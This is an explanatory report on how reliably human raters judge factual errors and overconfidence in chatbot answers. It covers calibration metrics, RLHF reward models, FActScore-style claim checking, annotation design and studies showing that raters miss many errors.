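# Human feedback on wrong and overconfident AI answers: how reliable the raters are and which tools help them check facts

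## What is a miscalibrated answer, and what can a rater say about it?

Human feedback is one of the main ways developers train and test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Raters, also called annotators, labellers or evaluators, are the people, paid or unpaid, who read a model's answers and judge whether they are true and whether the confidence they express is justified. Developers train models towards the answers that raters approve of, and use further judgements to estimate how often a finished model is wrong. Both uses depend on raters noticing errors and recognising when an answer's confidence is justified.

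An answer that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave on 4 August 2026 makes both tasks look hard. Asked how many migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had been putting this question and 21 others to five chatbots every day, and published its first results after ten weeks as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The Turkish news channel TRT Haber lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports that the fact checkers traced Gemini's number to a running total of 14,526 arrivals, minus the 2,316 who came in July. The subtraction is correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus one day in August. The Home Office figure for the six months, as Jones and Thompson reported in *Channel crossings by migrants down 41% in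 first half of 2026* (2026), was 11,884. Gemini's answer was 326 too high, an error of less than 3%.

Most of the chatbots got this question right, and Full Fact found reliable answers to many of the other questions too. If anything, that makes the rater's job harder, because the occasional error sounds just like the correct answers around it. TRT Haber reported that Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, complained that the chatbots sound equally confident whether the information is right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet.

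### Calibration in numbers and in words

Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Overconfidence means stating answers with more certainty than their accuracy justifies.

Take a model that gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and gets 70 of them right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Real models state many different levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), take the gap in each bin and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

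ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

In the example, all the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.20. ECE has two weaknesses. It changes with the number of bins, and a model can score 0 even when its confidence isn't very useful. If the same model had given 70% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader pick out the 30 wrong answers.

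The Brier score does without bins. For each answer it takes the stated probability p, subtracts y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and squares the difference:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, 70 answers contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and 30 contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, which averages to 0.25. If the model had given every answer 70% confidence, the score would have been 0.21. If it could partly separate right answers from wrong ones, it might give 60 answers 90% confidence, with 54 right, and the other 40 answers 40% confidence, with 16 right. It would still have 70 right answers and an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would fall to 0.15.

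For a group of answers with stated confidence c and accuracy a, the Brier score equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The second term does not depend on the stated confidence, so the score is lowest when c equals a. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule because reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Developers can use these rules in training as well as in testing. However, a better Brier score in a league table does not necessarily mean better calibration, because a(1 − a) shrinks as accuracy rises above one half, and a model can therefore lower its score just by getting more answers right.

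Chatbots seldom attach a percentage to an answer. They usually express confidence through wording, such as a flat statement, "probably" or "as far as I can tell". The same definition applies once someone has established how readers interpret that wording. If readers treat an unhedged sentence as at least 95% certain, and a model's unhedged sentences are right 85% of the time, the model is overconfident. But readers may interpret "probably" differently, and many measurements avoid this problem by asking the model for a number.

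ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did so with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions called for calculation or for picturing how objects move; others had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, and where it erred it tended to state too little confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% each time would have earned a Brier score of 0.1875, so Flash-Lite's stated confidence was worse than an honest admission of ignorance. Overconfidence is evidently not a fixed trait of language models. A number produced on request may also owe something to the wording of the request, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede.

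Calibration was much worse on much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its probability of success on each. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the success rate was 0.103, with a Brier score of 0.351 and an ECE of 0.513. The ECE almost equals the difference between 0.617 and 0.103, so nearly all the miscalibration must have been overconfidence. Some of the gap probably comes from the design, because selecting problems by the model's own estimates favours those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The probabilities were also forecasts about work still to be done, not confidence in finished answers. Even so, a forecast of 10% on every problem would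 have had a much better Brier score, about 0.09.

### What one answer can reveal

Each of these figures needed a hundred answers or more, but a rater usually has only one. If that answer is stated with 90% confidence and is wrong, the rater can call it wrong but not miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong. Ten answers are still too few, because a calibrated model that states 90% on all ten will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A hundred answers are enough, because a calibrated model that states 90% on each has less than a one in ten million chance of getting 70 or fewer right, if the answers are independent.

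A rater can learn little from a model's stated confidence alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several models to read values off images of charts and tables, with 102 answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. A rater looking at a single answer from each would typically see near-certainty in both, although only GPT-5.6-sol's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

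*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that, for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model's answers were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Stated confidence was a fairly reliable sign of which model had produced an answer. The models were guessing an author's age, which is an unusual task, so the result may not hold for ordinary factual questions.

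One answer usually proves nothing about calibration, but a false answer stated with 100% certainty is miscalibrated. Probabilities can also contradict each other. If a model is asked separately about four mutually exclusive options and states 40% confidence in each, the total is 160%, so at least one figure must be too high. A rater can see that without knowing the right answer. Asking the same question repeatedly can help too. When Full Fact tested several chatbots on when England last won a major football trophy, they answered 2025 on some days, the correct answer counting the women's European title, and 2022 on others. A model that splits evenly between two incompatible answers cannot be right more than half the time, however confident it sounds.

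But raters rarely see four probabilities or ten weeks of repeats. With a single answer, they can judge whether it is true and whether its tone fits the evidence behind it. The second judgement is a reasonable substitute for calibration. Gemini had worked out its figure from a running total instead of citing the official half-year count, and a careful person would have mentioned that. A rater who knew this could fairly call the unhedged tone unjustified, even if the number had been correct. A well-supported claim can also turn out to be false even though its author had good reason to be confident. If a rater marks tone down whenever an answer is wrong, the tone rating just repeats the judgement about whether the answer is true.

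### Truth and faithfulness

The question "Is it true?" also needs defining. An answer is true if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a source that someone supplied or the answer cites. A summary of a mistaken newspaper article can be faithful but false, and if the model corrects the mistake without saying so, the summary becomes true but is no longer faithful.

In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked one Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the Mayor of London over the city's priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the sort of fake news articles that the charity often debunks. A rater who checked the claim against those links might well have found nothing wrong. In the later test, several chatbots gave the weekly support payment for asylum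 seekers as £8.86, although according to TRT Haber it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A rater could also miss this error by checking the figure against a page written before the change.

Researchers sometimes remove the difference on purpose. For the main test in the same study as the chart quiz, Sánchez wrote a folder of fictional finance and insurance documents, so an answer was correct if the folder supported it, and there were no outside facts to check. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol got 82.9% of its 123 answers right. The verdicts were still open to dispute. An audit of the automatic grader found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers, and two of the 41 questions conflicted with their own documents. Mistakes in the reference labels, which are the verdicts researchers treat as correct, carry over into every calibration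 figure calculated from them.

The small-boats answer fails on both counts, since no source gave 12,210 for January to June. Yet someone who looked up the two numbers in the subtraction without checking which dates the total covered would have found both numbers.

### From a judgement to a training signal

Raters can express a judgement in several forms. Here is what each might look like for Gemini's answer.

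| Form of feedback | What the rater provides | Applied to the figure of 12,210 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between two answers | Prefers a rival answer that gives 11,884 |
| Rating | A score on a scale | 2 out of 5 for accuracy |
| Marked passage | The words that are wrong | Highlights "12,210" |
| Written correction | Replacement text | "11,884, according to the Home Office" |
| Critique | An explanation of the fault | "The total includes 1 August, so taking away July leaves one day too many" |

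A comparison is quick to make but contains very little information, because it always picks one answer, even when both are false, and gives no reason for the choice. Ratings can show that both answers are bad, though one rater's 2 may be another's 3. Marking passages is most useful for long answers of uneven quality. Sánchez documents a case in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 mixed accurate tables of numbers with fabricated claims, and a single score would not have separated the two. To write a correction, the rater has to know the right answer, which is often in doubt. A critique takes the most effort, but it is the only one of these forms that lets a second person check the rater's reasoning.

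Comparisons are the usual raw material for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well with raters or with a stand-in for them. The stand-in is necessary because training involves far more answers than people could read. Developers first train a reward model, which assigns every answer A a score r(A) and predicts the raters' choices from the difference between two scores:

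P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

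The formula has no term for truth. Truth affects r only through the raters' choices, so if the raters had accepted the figure of 12,210, the reward model would not have learned to penalize it. Calibration has even less influence, because each comparison covers one pair of answers and the procedure never compares a model's stated confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The reward model can learn only how raters reacted to the tone in which confidence was expressed.

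## How is a rater asked to judge the facts in an answer?

What a reward model learns from raters depends on what the developer asked them to do. A fact-rating task needs a unit of judgement, a rule for which statements to check, a set of labels, a body of evidence and a time limit. Each of these choices can change the result, even if the raters make no mistakes. Suppose a model gives this invented answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower:

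> The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1887. Gustave Eiffel designed it for a world's fair, and it was probably the tallest structure in the world until 1930. No building in Europe is more beautiful.

The date is wrong. Building work began in 1887, but the tower opened in 1889.

### The unit of judgement

The quickest design is to ask the rater for a single verdict on the whole answer. A strict rater would reject this answer because of the date, just as they would reject one with every fact wrong. If the rater judges each sentence separately, they reject the first, even though it is right about Paris, and probably accept the second. If the rater highlights wrong passages, they only need to mark "1887". This shows where the error is, but not whether the rater checked the unmarked words.

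Atomic claims each contain a single piece of information. They avoid these problems because the rater must judge each claim separately. The invented answer splits into five factual claims and one opinion.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Supported |
| It opened in 1887 | Not supported: it opened in 1889 |
| Gustave Eiffel designed it | Debatable: two engineers at his company drew the first plans |
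| The design was for a world's fair | Supported |
| It was probably the world's tallest structure until 1930 | Supported |
| No building in Europe is more beautiful | Opinion |

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned such a list into a percentage:

FActScore of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's overall score is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. If the rater credits Eiffel with the design, four of the five factual claims are supported and the invented answer scores 80%. If not, it scores 60%. If the rater also counts the opinion as an unsupported claim, the score falls to 67% or 50%. Raters with the same knowledge of the tower could give any of these four scores.

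Min and colleagues had three models, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, write short biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT generated a first list of atomic claims, and raters revised it, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other raters, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, then looked for each claim in the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those models are long out of date, but *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps its definitions and assumptions. A sentence can be too large a unit to judge, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

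One assumption is that every claim matters equally, so padding raises the score. Adding "The tower has four legs" and "Paris is in France" to the invented answer raises its score from 60% to 71%, even though the date is still wrong. The score also doesn't fall when an answer leaves out something important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but describes her exclusion from the succession without explaining how she became queen. They recommend publishing the share of refusals and the average number of claims next to the score.

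### What to check and what to call it

Min and colleagues chose biographies because most statements in them are specific and verifiable. Two raters independently checked a tenth of the material and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model. About 70% of the disagreements came from ambiguity, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was "a producer" if he had produced one music video. Another 21% came from rater mistakes.

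Other projects give raters different rules about what to judge. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, asked raters whether summaries matched short stories, and told them to ignore commentary on a story's themes. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told raters judging answers about images not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because the researchers want models to hedge. A rater who applied that rule broadly might leave "it probably opened in 1887" unmarked.

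Splitting an answer into claims can hide how confident the answer sounded. If the person or program doing the splitting drops the word "probably", the rater can't tell that the model hedged a true claim about the tower's height but stated a false date flatly. FActScore doesn't record that difference even if the word is kept, because it counts a hedged error and a flat one each as one unsupported claim. To judge overconfidence, a rater needs the original wording and a separate question about its tone.

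FActScore has three labels for claims: supported, not supported and irrelevant. "Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, they found a contradicting sentence for only 13. Another seven were mostly things that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. A trainer who treats all unsupported claims as false will therefore penalize some true ones. Separate labels for "contradicted", "no evidence found" and "sources disagree" would prevent that, but the rater would have more decisions to make.

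"Irrelevant" mostly applies to details that depend on an earlier error. If a biography wrongly states that a singer appeared in a certain programme, the claim that the programme is a TV show becomes irrelevant. Irrelevant claims still count toward the total number of claims, so one mistake can lower the score more than once.

A "cannot tell" rating describes the rater's knowledge, not the claim. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) let graders of their study's answers choose "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and settled the "I don't know" cases as a group. Without that option, the graders would have had to guess in those cases, and their guesses would have looked like any other verdict.

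### Evidence and time

A claim without support in one source may have support in another. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. One concerned a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books listed.

Mickus and colleagues allowed only the image as evidence, so their raters had to mark a true statement as an error if the image did not support it. The ratings therefore measure whether an answer is faithful to the image, not whether it is true. The rule is not easy to follow, and *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) found that raters treated correct general knowledge inconsistently.

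The budget often decides how long a rater can spend. Min and colleagues paid $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost about $4 to check. If all of that went to wages, a rater had 10 to 16 minutes for an answer with 26 to 41 claims, or less than 40 seconds per claim. That may be enough time to look up when a tower opened, but probably not to establish who designed it. The cost also led Min and colleagues to develop an automatic version of the check. Subbiah and colleagues paid each rater $100 for 96 summaries, or roughly a dollar for checking 139 words against a story of 767 words on average.

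### When the design changes the result

If the instructions don't define "error", the count may depend mostly on who does the counting. Reiter, in *A bad way to measure hallucination*, compared several uses of one popular method, in which raters saw the statistics of a basketball game and sentences from a report on it, and counted the correct and incorrect facts. For reports written by people, the original study found an average of 0.07 errors in every four sentences. Two later teams repeated it with crowd workers and got 0.66 and 1.525. One of those teams also asked colleagues and students to rate a random selection of the texts, and got 0.0625. The highest average is about 24 times the lowest. Reiter estimates that the true average is about 0.5, based on a more careful count of errors in whole reports.

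One sentence in the task stated that the Warriors pulled away by outscoring the Nuggets 42–25 in the last 12 minutes. That period finished 25–25, and the Warriors lost. Reiter counts three errors: the score, the word "outscored" and the claim that the Warriors pulled away. A rater who looks only for wrong numbers would count one. Reiter suspects that this ambiguity and careless work explain much of the spread in error counts, and recommends having raters mark each error before anyone counts. Reiter helped develop a method of this kind and so is not a neutral judge, but the marks let a second person see what a rater counted.

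Even careful marking can leave many errors undiscovered. Subbiah and colleagues first asked raters for one verdict on each of 96 summaries by models that were recent at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers on Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. The researchers then had three Upwork freelancers judge every sentence and explain each error they found. The freelancers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually accept labels with that much agreement as correct.

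These labels were badly incomplete. The freelancers had found errors in 35 summaries. Subbiah and colleagues added errors they had found themselves and errors found by new freelancers who had seen a list of possible errors written by GPT-4. After they removed false alarms, the total rose to 60 summaries, so the freelancers using the sentence-by-sentence protocol had identified only 58% of the summaries with errors.

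In one story, the narrator invites a woman to be his valentine, says her heart is his, and then cuts it out. The summary described someone who dreams of finding love. The freelancers missed this mistake, although it is obvious once pointed out. High agreement evidently did not protect against errors that everyone overlooked.

No single protocol was sufficient. The researchers, who had agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussing them, still missed 11 faulty summaries that the sentence-by-sentence raters had caught. GPT-4's suggestions helped raters find the most errors, but also led them to accept some that were not errors. Fiction needs more interpretation than a biography does, so the share of missed errors may be lower for plain facts. But even the final list of 60 is probably incomplete, because each new protocol had found errors that the others missed.

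### Marking words and keeping the disagreement

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition for error-detecting systems in 14 languages, uses a dataset called Mu-SHROOM that records both the majority verdict and how many raters disagreed with it. Raters highlight the wrong parts of an answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) then gets a soft label, which is the share of raters who marked it, and a hard label, which records only whether a majority did. Suppose six raters read the Eiffel Tower answer. If all six mark "1887" and two also mark "Gustave Eiffel", the soft labels are 1.00 for the date and 0.33 for the name, and only the date gets a positive hard label.

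A trainer learns from a thumbs-down only that a rater disliked something about the answer. Soft labels show which words raters objected to and how many raters objected, so training could discourage the date strongly and the designer's name weakly. However, a soft label is not the probability that a claim is false, because an error that all six raters overlook gets a label of 0.

A low share may also reflect different highlighting habits. Mickus and colleagues asked three raters to mark each of the 20,000 answers about images in their dataset. When a model wrote in French that a black sheep was grazing, all three objected, but one marked the entire answer, another marked two long stretches, and the third marked four shorter ones.

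*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as errors were marked by only one of the three raters. A majority rule would discard all of those characters. A rater who highlights whole sentences contributes far more characters than one who highlights single words, so these percentages don't measure how many facts the raters disagreed on.

Raters in this dataset also named the type of error, so a trainer can see whether a model invented an object or misdescribed a real one. This method requires several readings of every answer. Mickus and colleagues recruited 12 raters per language, who each worked through about 1,250 answers in a month for about €15 an hour. Three readings still give only a coarse measure, because the share of raters who marked a given character can only be 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00 if anyone marked it at all (*SKstars at SHROOM*, 2026). Even so,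 a competition that used this dataset treated raters' disagreement as something for systems to predict. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports that systems were scored partly on how closely their probabilities followed the share of raters who had marked each character.

### Correcting the answer

Asking raters to correct an answer, rather than only highlight its errors, also supplies the right facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, asked 40 people to rewrite Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers to make them accurate, while a word processor recorded each deletion and insertion. One answer gave "Sex, Lies, and Videotape", dated 1993, as David Sandberg's first film as a director. A participant replaced it with "Lights Out", from 2016, and deleted a sentence about the prize the wrong film had won. A trainer can have the model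 imitate the corrected answer, or pair it with the original for a comparison in which the two differ mainly in their facts.

Rewriting also seemed to make raters more thorough than highlighting did. Liu and colleagues counted the tokens that at least half of the raters had changed or marked, and found an average of 269 per answer with rewriting and 195 with highlighting. Average agreement, not corrected for chance, was 0.756 with rewriting and 0.462 with highlighting.

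The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the people rewriting could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original raters had only Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues also counted every deletion as an error found, even when participants removed accurate words while rephrasing. Each rewrite took about four minutes, and participants earned the equivalent of $5.50 for a session of about an hour. Four people rewrote each answer, so their pay came to roughly $1.50 per answer.

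A source document can make corrections easier, because the rater no longer has to search for the facts. Ashktorab and colleagues studied this at IBM, where a model drafts replies to staff questions from a company document and a rater edits the drafts into training examples. One question was how many days of maternity leave an employee would get. The model's reply was false, and the right correction was to say that it didn't know and refer the employee to a manager. A thumbs-down would not have shown whether the model should have given a different number or said it didn't know.

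Raters can carry a draft's errors into the training examples. Ashktorab and colleagues gave 34 employees eight drafts each, four of them false, from the now outdated model Flan-T5-XXL. On a rubric of six yes/no questions, the finished replies averaged 5.77 when the draft was right and 4.34 when it was false. Part of that gap may arise because the false and accurate drafts answered different questions. Participants rejected most of the false drafts, but 12 of the 34 used text from at least one. A model trained on one of the finished replies would learn from both the false statement that staff could book a private hotel stay on the company credit card and the correct rule, which was to use their own card.

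## How many factual errors do raters miss?

The freelancers who checked story summaries sentence by sentence found 58% of the faulty ones, and the list of errors used to calculate that figure was probably incomplete. Every estimate of what raters miss has this problem, because nobody has a full list of the errors in a long answer. Researchers have to build a longer list than the raters did and count what the raters left out.

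In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), raters and a language model separately marked suspected errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Other people, who could see what the raters and model had marked, then decided which of these were real errors. Researchers call this last step adjudication.

### Errors in medical answers

The questions were ones a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infections. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B wrote 401 of the 541 answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 and was instructed to insert a factual error. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

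Eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers served as first-pass raters. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. Each rater first scored the whole answer for accuracy on a three-point scale, then checked it section by section, with sections separated by line breaks. They marked false statements and statements that misjudged certainty, risk or urgency, so overconfidence counted as an error. One example in the instructions was the claim that normal body temperature is always 98.6°F, which is too certain because temperature varies from person to person.

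Cecil and Freedman focused on 1,741 sections that at least two raters had read and that all of those raters thought contained a claim. In 1,333 of these sections no rater found an error, in 6 every rater found one, and in the other 402 the raters disagreed.

GPT-5 then checked the sections. Its prompt described errors as fairly rare and required it to be very confident before reporting one, but it still flagged 389 sections that no rater had flagged. Those and the 402 disputed sections made up 95% of the 834 that went to adjudication. Most of the rest were sections where GPT-4.1 was supposed to plant an error, but nobody had found one.

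Two groups of adjudicators, hired through the online platform Prolific, each judged all 834 sections. The 21 medical experts were general practitioners who earned $130 an hour and answered from their own knowledge. The 156 fact checkers earned about $30 an hour and had to look for a trustworthy source. Adjudicators in both groups gave a first verdict and then read the comments that had flagged the section as suspect, without knowing whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact checkers in 596.

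Cecil and Freedman built two sets of reference labels from these verdicts and the sections that nobody had questioned. They used the labels to calculate recall, the share of known errors that a rater flags, and precision, the share of a rater's flags that are right.

| Reference labels from | Who did the flagging | Recall of errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | A single first-pass rater | 21% | 87% |
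| Medical experts | GPT-5 | 71% | 90% |
| Fact checkers | A single first-pass rater | 20% | 75% |
| Fact checkers | GPT-5 | 80% | 90% |

A typical rater missed about four in five errors, although most of what they flagged really was an error. If three such raters missed errors independently, a majority vote would catch only about 11% of the errors.

First-pass raters in every group missed most of the errors. The AI researchers found 35% to 37% of them, the students 22% to 23%, and the medical professionals 11% to 12%. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections, but the medical professionals were the only ones who did not have to look anything up.

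GPT-5 could not replace the raters either. It passed about 170 sections in which the medical experts saw an error, and first-pass raters had flagged well over 100 of those.

### What the 20% depends on

Adjudicators mostly saw sections already suspected of containing an error. Unless an error was planted, it never reached them if every rater and GPT-5 overlooked it, so it isn't counted as missed. True recall could therefore be lower than the table shows, both for people and for GPT-5.

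The method also favours whoever supplies the possible errors for adjudication. Each of GPT-5's flags that the adjudicators upheld was added to the list of known errors, which raised the model's recall. To see how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times on GPT-5 and nine times on Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the new flags to adjudication. GPT-5's median recall fell to 67% against the medical experts' labels and 74% against the fact checkers'. Gemini's was 59% and 65%. Precision fell to between 81% and 83%, but some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had adjudicated. Both models still found about three times as many of the known errors as a single rater did.

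Raters missed some errors because they and the medical experts defined errors differently. The raters' instructions did not require them to verify references, whereas the experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. About a fifth of the sections with confirmed errors had a comment about a citation, and about a fifth had one about missing information. Many of those sections also had other faults, so the comments do not show how many errors a stricter definition would exclude.

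The comments may also have swayed the adjudicators. A medical expert who at first saw no error, or wanted to do more research, was then asked how they would judge the section if the comments were correct, which is a leading question. The medical experts reported an error before reading the comments in 65% of cases, and only afterwards in another 20%. Even if all the later verdicts were mistakes and no first-pass rater had flagged any of those sections, recall would still be only about 27%.

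Some of the missed errors were not trivial. In 35% of their initial verdicts, the medical experts said the section contained false information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

### Why 85% agreement can mean so little

A common way to check raters' work is to have two of them judge the same item and see how often they agree. By that test the first-pass raters did well. Cecil and Freedman counted every pair of raters who had judged the same section, 13,217 pairs in all:

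| Verdicts of the two raters | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both found an error | 313 |
| Both found no error | 10,859 |
| They disagreed | 2,045 |

Raw agreement is (313 + 10,859) ÷ 13,217 = 84.5%. But two raters who rarely flag errors will agree most of the time whatever they read, because both will usually answer "no error". Chance-corrected agreement accounts for this.

The 13,217 pairs contain 26,434 verdicts, of which 2 × 313 + 2,045 = 2,671 are flags, or 10.1%. If two raters each flagged 10.1% of sections at random, both would flag the same section 0.101² = 1.0% of the time, and both would pass it 0.899² = 80.8% of the time. Luck alone would therefore produce 81.8% agreement. The corrected figure is the actual improvement over luck divided by the largest possible improvement:

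(0.845 − 0.818) ÷ (1 − 0.818) = 0.027 ÷ 0.182 ≈ 0.15

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The flags alone lead to the same conclusion. When one rater in a pair flagged a section, the other also flagged it only 23% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The two usual measures, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, have this form. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from each rater's own flagging rate. Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's verdicts, as the calculation above does, and can handle any number of raters, missing verdicts and ordered scales. Cecil and Freedman report an alpha of 0.15 for these sections.

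Similar raw agreement can produce very different kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), two people judged 150 examples, with a language model suggesting possible errors. They agreed 88% of the time, only slightly more than the medical raters, but their kappa was 0.73. That kappa corresponds to only about 56% agreement by chance, because their verdicts were much more evenly divided than the medical raters' verdicts.

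| Who judged | Raw agreement | Expected from luck | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass raters of medical answers | 85% | 82% | 0.15 |
| Medical experts adjudicating them | 81% | 80% | 0.05 |
| Fact checkers adjudicating them | 67% | 62% | 0.15 |
| Raters in *Fine-Grained Detection* | 88% | 56% | 0.73 |

Even a high corrected score would not prove that the raters were right, as the story summaries showed. First-pass raters were unanimous on 1,339 medical sections, in which they marked only six errors. GPT-5 found five of those six. But if a developer treated the raters' verdicts as the truth, GPT-5's precision would be only 2%, because almost everything else it flagged would count as a false alarm. Adjudicators who examined its flags upheld 90% of them. Without adjudication, the developer would probably reject a useful checker because the raters had missed the errors it found.

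### Good ratings for answers with errors

Many developers ask raters only to judge the answer as a whole. Cecil and Freedman compared each answer's average accuracy rating with the share of its sections that contained an error. Ratings tended to fall as that share rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Differences in the share of faulty sections therefore account for only about 15% of the variation in ratings (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

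Of the answers with three or more sections, most of those that received the highest possible average rating had at least one faulty section, and in several more than half the sections were faulty. When an answer had only one or two sections and all of them contained errors, the most common rating was still "fully accurate".

The top rating was meant for answers whose medical claims were all accurate, so raters' willingness to forgive small slips in a helpful answer, however reasonable, cannot fully explain the errors they missed. We may learn even less about individual facts from the comparisons used in RLHF, because they also reflect style and helpfulness.

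### Gaps in other datasets

Cecil and Freedman applied the same method to labels from *MedExpert*, for which Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the answers came from five models, including Llama-2 Chat 7B and OpenBioLLM-70B, which are now badly outdated. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on MedExpert and sent medical experts 124 sections where the model and the clinicians' labels conflicted.

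In 65 of those sections, GPT-5 flagged something the clinicians had left unmarked. The adjudicators found an error in 51 of them, or 78%. One answer said some bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that draws fluid from the womb through a needle. The adjudicator called this a major error, because a patient should report such bleeding. Another answer wrongly described the patient lying with her feet in stirrups during the test, an error unlikely to hurt anyone.

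The 78% is a share of GPT-5's disputed flags. The share of all errors that the clinicians missed is unknown. MedExpert's clinicians were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm, so they may have noticed the stirrups but not marked them. In the other 59 sections, the clinicians had marked an error and GPT-5 had not, and the adjudicators upheld 32 of those.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in news summaries. It compared two older sets of human labels with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adjudicators then re-judged 141 summaries on which the labels and the two models did not all agree. In 44 of these, both models flagged an error where the human raters had marked none, and the adjudicators agreed with the models on 43.

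That is close to unanimous, but the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' reasons. The labels also flagged some summaries wrongly. Both models found no errors in 40 summaries that the labels called faulty, and the adjudicators agreed with the models about 27 of them. In the larger dataset, a summary counted as faulty if even one of three experts gave it less than full marks, a rule strict enough to produce some false alarms.

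*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked a broader set of human labels, and most of the errors it found were supported claims marked as unsupported. The researchers collected 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each claim came with a document and a human label for whether the document supported it. They used four language models to find doubtful labels, then inspected the 344 most suspicious cases. They judged 117 labels wrong, or 6.7% of the whole collection, and another 159 items ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, the collection had more supported claims than before, so most of the corrections must have changed labels from unsupported to supported.

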